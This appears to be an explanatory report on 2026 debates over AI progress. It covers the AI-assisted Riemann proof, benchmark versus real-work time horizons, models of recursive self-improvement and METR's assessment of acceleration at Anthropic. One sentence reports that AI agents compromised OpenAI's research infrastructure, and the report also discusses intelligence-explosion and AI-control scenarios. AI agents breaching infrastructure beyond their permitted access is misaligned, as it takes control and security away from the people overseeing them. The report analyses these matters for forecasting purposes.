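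In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows general intelligence, arguing that Claude couldn't have done it without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. That may be true of this proof, though Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". But models answer the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems without a mathematician steering them, so hard mathematics doesn't always require such guidance.

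Marcus also complains that the proof is 250,000 pages long and has yielded no new techniques. Alpöge has since admitted that the page count was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real figure is about 60,000. Mathematicians can barely read the proof, so it is too early to say whether it contains new ideas.

Marcus's best point is that Claude relied on Lean, which checks proofs, and on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had spent years building. Biology and business have nothing like it. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, an astonishing feat of chess that led to little else. That comparison understates Claude's range, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while general-purpose models also write software and play unfamiliar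 games. But Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far that prediction looks right.

### The physical world

LeCun now makes a narrower argument than the one about errors. He left Meta to build "world models", which learn how the physical world works so that they can predict the results of actions. In Dina (2026), *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he still calls language models a dead end. But according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he granted in an October 2026 speech in Seoul that they excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. He said that most information about the real world is much less predictable. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while companies still have no car that can drive itself everywhere and no robot that can do a new task without training.

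The results in mathematics aren't evidence about this limit. ARC-AGI-3 is slightly more relevant, since ARC Prize observed Astra building compact models of the rules of unfamiliar games. But those games have simple, exact rules, unlike a busy street.

In 2022 Marcus also listed five things that he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029. One was cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, and LeCun's remarks about robots suggest that this prediction still holds. Another was converting arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check, and Claude's work in Lean has brought AI close to that. These predictions are useful because people can tell when they fail. People can't test the title of an essay Marcus published that year, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in the same way, because they would have to measure whether progress had slowed, which requires the interval scale that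 Lewis says nobody has.

How much these remaining limits matter depends on the forecast. AI that can't drive or cook couldn't replace most workers, but it might still automate AI research, which happens mainly on computers. That milestone depends on whether the work can be checked. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to generalize to anything "you can definitely test", in which he includes making AI better at making AI. Marcus expects them to stay mostly within mathematics. AI research is only partly testable, because a computer can check whether a new training method lowers a model's loss but not whether the researchers chose the right experiment to run.

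## The view that benchmarks overstate change in real work

Most benchmarks cover only the part of a job that is easy to test. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that their tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, and that a lot of human work is none of these. A critic can therefore accept the forecasters' trends, and even expect them to continue, but deny that they imply a transformation. AI might do badly at the untested work, or people might take decades to reorganize their work around AI.

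### From a better model to a changed economy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the argument about reorganization in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. "Normal" is a weaker word here than it sounds, because they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They divide technological change into stages that run at different speeds:

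- Researchers develop better methods, such as a more capable language model.
- Companies turn the methods into applications that do something useful.
- People and organizations adopt the applications.
- Institutions change their rules, training and division of labor to take advantage of them.

Trends in compute and time horizons describe only the first stage, in which methods improve. That can happen within months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expected the large economic and social effects to take decades.

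Their example of a misleading test is the bar exam. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers, but lawyers' work isn't answering exam questions, and the exam gives little weight to skills that are hard to test. They also describe a program that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it at a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that the doctor had noticed the problem. The program was much simpler than a modern language model, but its failure gives hospitals good reason to be cautious about new programs.

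The number of people who use AI is also a poor measure of how much it has changed work. In an August 2024 survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. That share is almost certainly higher now, because the survey predates agents that can work for hours on their own.

By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues had moved closer to the forecasters' view of the technology. They still expect human and organizational change to set the pace, but they don't treat obstacles as permanent. Skeptics answer predictions that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases by pointing out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that this is an obstacle, but they think skeptics should also ask whether trials could become faster, for instance by testing some drugs in simulation.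 They also criticize people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

They concede more about recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. They take it seriously and plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning. The papers that expert reviewers rejected were the first results of this program. Their disagreement with the forecasters is much easier to resolve because they have said what kind of evidence would change their minds, and if agents' papers start to pass review, the gap they describe is closing.

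### AI companies adopt AI quickly

Forecasters have a good reply to the argument from slow adoption. A company that wants to automate its own AI research doesn't need hospitals, courts or schools to change. It builds the tool, employs the people who use it and can rewrite its procedures whenever it likes. A failed experiment wastes compute but rarely hurts anyone.

OpenAI's September 2026 report on its own research suggests that its researchers adopted coding agents very quickly. The median researcher by usage used them only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using over $600 worth a day at the prices outside customers pay. The top tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had run for less total time than the staff worked. Attendance fell at some teams' office hours for help with broken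 experiments, and one team stopped holding them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

These figures measure use, and a researcher can spend $23,000 without learning much. But they show that adoption at an AI company can take months. The public may also be slow to find out what AI can do inside these companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models than the ones they release and run them with far more compute than their customers use.

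This reply holds for forecasts of an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher, since both are capabilities inside a company, but not for forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Those need a further argument that automated research would lead to transformative AI, for example that superintelligence would find ways around clinical trials, building permits and untrained staff. Kapoor and colleagues call confidence in this "technological determinism". They don't show that it is wrong, but a forecaster who relies on it should explain how each obstacle would disappear, which extrapolating time horizons doesn't do.

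The worst outcomes in *AI 2027* occur in its race ending, which requires people to give AI a great deal of control, but only in two governments and a few companies. Slow adoption by law firms and hospitals would do little to prevent those outcomes.

### How AI does on the companies' own research tasks

Naam's criticism is harder for the forecasters to answer, because it concerns the work they expect AI to automate. The data come from inside OpenAI and Google, so slow adoption can't explain them.

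Naam compares three horizons at an 80% success rate: the one each company reports for AI on its own work, the one implied by the same model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the one on *AI 2027*'s original path. Naam also estimates the horizon of the best model as of September 1, 2026 at 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. The table uses these figures to convert Naam's other ratios into approximate hours.

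| 80% time horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| On the company's own work | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Implied by benchmarks, same model | 6.6 hours (33 times) | 6.2 hours (41 times) |
| On *AI 2027*'s path | 22 hours (111 times) | 17 hours (114 times) |
| Implied by benchmarks, best model | 26.7 hours (133 times) | 26.7 hours (177 times) |

The first comparison is the most useful. *AI 2027* described faster progress than its authors' median forecasts, so a large gap from that scenario is less surprising. The 26.7 hours for the best model is much longer than any 80% horizon METR has measured in a public model. METR's longest horizon in November was 27 hours at 50% success. The usual ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons implies 4.5 to 7 hours at 80%, which is consistent with the 6.6 hours in the table.

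OpenAI and METR measure success very differently. In September, OpenAI explained that it looks at tasks its researchers gave to agents instead of preparing tasks itself. It sorts them by an estimate of how long a person would need, and an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded. It excludes tasks whose outcome is uncertain. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

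Google's figure comes from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. Naam says Google is only starting to match OpenAI's disclosures, so OpenAI's data deserve more weight.

#### Could the mismatch explain the gap?

Errors in the task lengths probably explain some of the gap. Nobody times a person on OpenAI's tasks, so the lengths could be badly wrong. An error as large as the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered for METR's tasks would reduce a 33-fold gap to about 14-fold.

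The short end of the scale is also unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder between 2 and 30 minutes in length. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a slight improvement in ability could move the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and shrink the gap from 33-fold to 13-fold.

Converting the index to a time horizon also adds error, but this is unlikely to be the main cause. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a formula under which a factor of 33 corresponds to 0.95 units on the index, or about 1.7 years of progress at the usual rate. An error that large would probably have shown up in METR's direct measurements.

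The true gap is larger than the measured one because over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI involved at least one human intervention, whereas METR's models work alone. METR's automatic scoring may also be too generous, since a program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. METR reports in its FAQ on time horizons that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole rather than with automatic tests.

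#### What if some tasks are impossible?

METR tries to choose tasks that someone can do, but researchers at a company may ask agents for things that can't work, give them too little information, or have them use broken infrastructure. An agent's failure on such a task isn't evidence about its abilities.

Impossible tasks could shorten the measured time horizon much more at 80% success than at 50%. If a share f of tasks is impossible and success on the rest follows METR's curve with a β of 1, the measured 80% horizon is (1 − 5f) times what it would be without the impossible tasks, and the 50% horizon is (1 − 2f) times what it would be.

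| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon too short by a factor of | 80% horizon too short by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 15% | 1.4 | 4 |
| 19% | 1.6 | 20 |
| 20% | 1.7 | No 80% horizon at all |

If slightly more than 19% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, that would be enough to produce the 33-fold gap. An 80% horizon on real work is therefore sensitive to the share of impossible tasks, and Naam's headline ratios all depend on that horizon.

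The gap at 50% success is a better test of how much impossible tasks explain. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts the 50% horizon at roughly two to three hours. The benchmark figure of 6.6 hours at 80% corresponds to about 26 to 40 hours at 50%, so the gap is roughly 10- to 20-fold. Impossible tasks could explain a factor of only about 1.6, which leaves most of this gap unexplained, though they may well account for much of the 33-fold gap at 80%.

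#### Perhaps Anthropic is far ahead

Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published nothing as detailed. Only one company needs to succeed at automating research, so a large Anthropic lead would weaken the criticism considerably.

But a 33-fold gap is five doublings, so the lead would have to be about 18 months at METR's recent pace. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". METR later estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't rule out a lead, but the public evidence doesn't suggest one of 18 months on ordinary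 research work.

Agents can also speed up research without being reliable. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task that the agent has a 46% chance of completing, and needs 20 minutes to write the request and check the result. If the attempt fails, the researcher does the task by hand. The average time is then

20 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 117 minutes,

so the work goes about 1.5 times as fast, even though the agent fails more often than not. The benefit disappears if requesting and checking take more than 83 minutes. A short 80% horizon is therefore strong evidence that AI can't replace researchers yet, but weak evidence that it isn't helping them.

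### Is the gap growing?

If AI's time horizon on real work stays 10 to 20 times shorter than on benchmarks, forecasts based on benchmarks are only 12 to 16 months too early at the recent growth rate measured by METR, and a forecaster could add that delay. Naam also claims that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly, which is more damaging to these forecasts because the delay would keep getting longer.

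A two-hour horizon must double ten times to reach a work-year of 2,000 hours. That takes three years if each doubling takes 3.6 months, almost six years if it takes seven months, and ten years if it takes a year. As with METR's own horizons, the growth rate matters more than the starting point.

Naam's evidence for slow growth at OpenAI covers only June to October 2026. At METR's recent pace, the time horizon would have slightly more than doubled in those four months. A large error in the classifier's judgments could hide that growth, especially at the unstable 80% level.

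OpenAI found that its researchers were also giving agents longer and more high-level tasks over the course of the year. When people learn that a tool can handle their simple requests, they tend to give it harder ones, so success rates can stay flat while the tool improves. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

New security restrictions may also have caused agents to fail at tasks they could have done in June. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with many more restrictions. On August 7 it moved its Astra model to higher-security environments.

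From January to July, OpenAI's success rates generally rose across several ranges of task length, but this isn't enough to establish a doubling time. The company data support Naam's claim that real research is much harder for AI than benchmarks are, but they don't yet show that AI is improving slowly at real research.

### Work that a computer can't check

Naam thinks benchmark makers favor clear-cut tasks because they need to score the answers mechanically. METR has tried to measure what such benchmarks leave out. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

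By September, the next models had improved on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on these tasks, mainly because of its performance in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The task tests research ability fairly directly, because designing a good evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, and METR's researchers design evaluations professionally.

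Models are getting better at designing evaluations, though. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A model can seemingly meet that bar without being useful in practice. The ratings are also ordinal, so nobody can use them to calculate a doubling time or predict when AI will design evaluations that METR wants to use.

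In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments to test Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). Such arguments have no answer key, but informed people can still tell better ones from worse ones, much as an experienced researcher can tell which of two ideas is more promising. The comparison is loose, though, because a researcher who picks a bad experiment eventually sees it fail, while a philosopher may never find out that an argument was bad. AI could therefore learn to choose experiments well and remain a poor judge of philosophy.

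Checkability also doesn't explain all of OpenAI's data. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models, even though a computer can measure the speed and correctness of such software. These failures are probably due more to the size and complexity of the codebases, one of the gaps that Lifland and FutureSearch allowed for in 2025.

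Kapoor and colleagues may therefore be right about a gap between benchmarks and real research, but the gap has at least two causes, and one could disappear without the other. More training on automatically scored problems could help models with difficult code without improving their research judgment. OpenAI's agents still did very little high-level planning in August, measured by how much text they wrote for it. They may have been bad at planning, or researchers may just have preferred to do it themselves.

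### Data that would settle the dispute

AI companies could resolve much of this without revealing how they train their models. They could take a few hundred tasks that their researchers delegated in, say, June 2026, freeze the code and instructions, and run every later model on them. Because the tasks wouldn't change, a rise in the success rate could only come from better models or better software around them. If the horizon on this set doubled about every four months, forecasters could keep their trend and add a year or so to their dates, but if it doubled once a year, their dates for automated research would be far too early.

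Skilled people should attempt a random sample of the same tasks. Their times would replace the estimated task lengths, and their failures would show how many tasks are impossible. The researcher who asked for the work, rather than a classifier, should judge whether the result was usable. The companies should also report results with and without human help, at the 50% success level as well as the 80% level.

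Anthropic's figures would be especially valuable because they would show directly whether it has a large lead. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. OpenAI has said that governments should require all such companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

Testing the argument about adoption requires records from ordinary employers, since even complete data from AI companies would not be enough. Those records would need to show how many hours of work AI does without supervision, how much time people spend correcting it, and whether output and profits rise as a result. A forecaster who expects an economic transformation soon after research is automated should say how large they expect these figures to be a year after that happens.

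## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

An agent that fails at half of its tasks can still save a researcher time. Most forecasts that transformative AI will arrive soon depend on how much time such agents save, and on whether the faster research produces AI that saves even more. In *AI 2027*, the step from a superhuman coder to AI that beats people at all AI research tasks ends in the summer of 2027. Without AI's help, that step would end in the autumn of 2030.

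Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain that forecasters worry most about software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, one company's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now.

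### The feedback equation

Tom Davidson, one of the co-authors, and others who model this feedback use an equation that economists first applied to human research:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of a company's software, including its algorithms and training methods, and E is research effort. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and it is lower if they duplicate each other's work. β sets how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software:

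growth rate = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed staff, growth slows as A rises, because the researchers have already found the easy improvements. A company can keep growth steady by hiring more researchers. The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are how many times software eventually doubles each time effort doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table shows how quickly this happens, assuming λ is 0.6.

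| Returns to research effort (r) | Each doubling of software takes |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20% longer than the one before |
| 1 | As long as the one before |
| 1.2 | 7% less time than the one before |
| 1.9 | 18% less time than the one before |

The last two rows match the range of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research, 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

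*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the evidence on returns inconclusive but strong enough to justify preparing for accelerating growth. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of AI matching people at every task.

AI doesn't do all the research yet, so better software raises total research effort by less than the equation assumes. If doubling software (A) multiplies effort (E) by only 2^ε, progress keeps accelerating on its own only when ε × r is above 1. With r at 1.9, each doubling of software must raise effort by at least 44%, and with r at 1.2, by at least 78%. AI can therefore speed up research a good deal without starting an explosion. Chan and colleagues think the gains from AI haven't reached this threshold but are probably approaching it.

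### Harder ideas and scarce compute

Chip makers, farm scientists and drug developers have all needed many more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that this pattern of ideas getting harder to find is a strong reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. But the equation already includes this effect as β. His objection succeeds only if β is larger than λ, and the estimates of r suggest that it isn't.

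Those estimates may be too high, though. They come from years in which companies' compute grew very fast, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most efficiency gains came from changes that help more at larger scale. If the estimates include some gains from bigger computers as gains from research, r would be lower for AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how well extra labor can make up for a shortage of compute. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high if one input can easily replace the other and zero if a company needs both in fixed proportions. The table shows how effective research effort changes when labor grows and compute doesn't, assuming the two start out equally important.

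| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

If σ is below 1, a million AI researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

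Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite results depending on how they measured compute. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages and companies bought far more of it, which gives a σ of 2.58. But frontier models also grew, so the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. When they counted such experiments instead of raw compute, they got −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

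Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI. As they admit, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments predict what works at full scale. DeepMind planned Chinchilla from runs that used about a two-hundredth of the model's compute, which is encouraging. But the transformer's advantage over older networks was much smaller at small scale, so a company relying on small experiments could have underrated one of the field's most important ideas. Chan and colleagues say more data is needed, and AI companies hold most of it.

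Ege Erdil, who has probably studied this question as closely as anyone, led the 2024 study of research returns that Google DeepMind and Whitfill and Wu both discuss. The study found that the returns might be high enough for an explosion. Erdil still expects full automation much later than the AI Futures Project does, largely because Erdil thinks research needs compute and experiments as well as thought. If that is right, software progress can't get far ahead of the supply of chips, and companies need years to build more chip factories and power plants.

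Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the share of work that only humans can do as shrinking while AI improves. The outcome then depends on how fast that share shrinks, which nobody has good data on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds possible shortages of compute for running the AI researchers and for training their successors. Training is also expensive and slow, and a single run can take three months or more.

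### From an Automated Coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project built these ideas into its AI Futures Model, which replaced the flawed *AI 2027* timelines model in December 2025. The simulation goes around a loop:

1. Human and AI coders together produce a certain amount of coding labor.
2. Coding labor and compute determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. Research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much the company learns from them.
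4. The resulting software improvements, multiplied by training compute, make the next AI better at both coding and research taste.

Until the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, AI helps mostly through coding. After that, gains come mainly from research taste until the company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and the feedback loop then continues toward superintelligence. The forecasters estimate that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's. The model doesn't assume an intelligence explosion, because compute limits the number of experiments and ideas get harder to find. In August 2026, the group began to account for the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better software, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

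In the August version, the forecasters also began to predict when the AC will arrive mainly from coding uplift rather than METR's time horizons. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the gain, (uplift − 1).

Kokotajlo, for example, put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of (uplift − 1) at five months, and the uplift of an AC at 20. So (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the AC would arrive around May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

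| Changed input | Months until the AC |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | 33 |
| Current uplift is 4 | 13 |
| The gain doubles every 10 months | 42 |

The choice of target hardly affects the forecast, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons. The doubling time matters most, and it is based on opinion. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, self-reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because one model was unusually far above the company's trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. The doubling time is still right if employees always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, but it is too short if they exaggerate more as they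 grow fonder of the tools.

Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating uplift, time horizons and the leading company's revenue all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weak evidence because the same person chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced such choices.

### Developers with and without AI

METR has run randomized trials to measure how AI affects the speed of software development. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, then compared how long the tasks took. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

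METR (2026) began a second trial that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. These figures correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, but both confidence intervals include a slowdown.

The second trial almost certainly understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people. Other developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

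METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up materially but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. The trials also never covered AI researchers inside the leading companies, who matter most to the forecasts and have better models and far more compute. The trials do show that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, which matters for the next kind of evidence because it depends on asking them.

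### What staff report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. The two measures differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project doesn't need one.

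Some evidence suggests that even the lower figures are too high. METR's own employees, who know how badly developers judged themselves in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of only two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the sample may lean toward enthusiasts.

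Anthropic's internal surveys are even weaker evidence. METR (2026) criticized one for its small sample and how it framed the questions. By October, staff answering informal Slack polls with emoji reactions were reporting an average speed-up of about 12 times.

Records of what people produce avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with the analysis, estimated what it means for research as a whole. In the simplest version, a researcher who used to spend half of their time coding, and now produces eight times as much code, gets an uplift of

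8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The overall gain from fast AI coders barely depends on how easily coding can substitute for other research work. If extra code is worth little without more of the other work, for example, researchers shift their time to thinking and planning and still gain about as much.

Kwa worries most that the new code is worth less than the old. Developers in METR's first trial wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for that, and for AI helping less with the most delicate code, lowers the uplift to about 2. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic's researchers in the spring of 2026 was 2.5.

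In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Chan and colleagues report that the share of research AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That is a very fast rise, but if AI did that 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

### Uplift and the pace of progress

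A company whose researchers work 2.5 times as fast doesn't improve its AI 2.5 times as fast, because its computers don't speed up with them. In a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that both Kwa and later critics use, the pace of software progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.5 makes software progress 2.5^0.55 ≈ 1.66 times as fast. If about half of all AI progress comes from software, as the *AI 2027* team estimated, overall progress is then (1.66 + 1)/2 ≈ 1.33 times as fast.

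Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that for AI to double the overall pace, it must make researchers roughly four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Cotra compares this to each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

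METR has examined whether anything like this is happening at Anthropic. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to go public. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a small team studied internal benchmark scores, training data and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team didn't test the unreleased models itself.

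Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the main calculation, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. This illustrates Gregory Lewis's objection that the data don't determine a scale with equal intervals.

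The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from companies other than Anthropic, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, so some of its later acceleration may have been catching up.

Still, there are good reasons to take the finding seriously. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing normal progress with a single jump when Mythos appeared. The unreleased models that METR added stay on the steeper line, which makes a lasting change more likely. The result also surprised people who had studied the question. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and according to Mowshowitz the METR team hadn't expected much acceleration either.

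Anthropic's private figures were similar. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These figures all come from one company's records, so they don't confirm each other as separate studies would.

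Outsiders can't check most of the case because Anthropic redacted evidence to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers have to decide how much to trust its judgment.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but subjectively estimated that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share, and one employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

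METR's conclusion about training compute leaves out the compute companies use for experiments. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that went to serving customers, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test will also buy more compute to test them.

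If labor and research compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of their combined effect under Greenblatt's formula and compute for 45%. Applying these shares to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. The calculation assumes that Anthropic could get more compute without paying much more per unit. If it couldn't, it would have expanded compute less than Tadepalli supposes, and AI would account for more of the acceleration.

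METR may have counted the extra compute as an effect of AI, since without AI there would have been fewer ideas worth testing. That is reasonable for estimating what would happen if AI disappeared. But a forecaster who wants to know whether the feedback loop can sustain itself should separate the extra compute from AI's other effects. Better software can multiply AI researchers within weeks, while Anthropic can't keep quadrupling its spending on compute for long.

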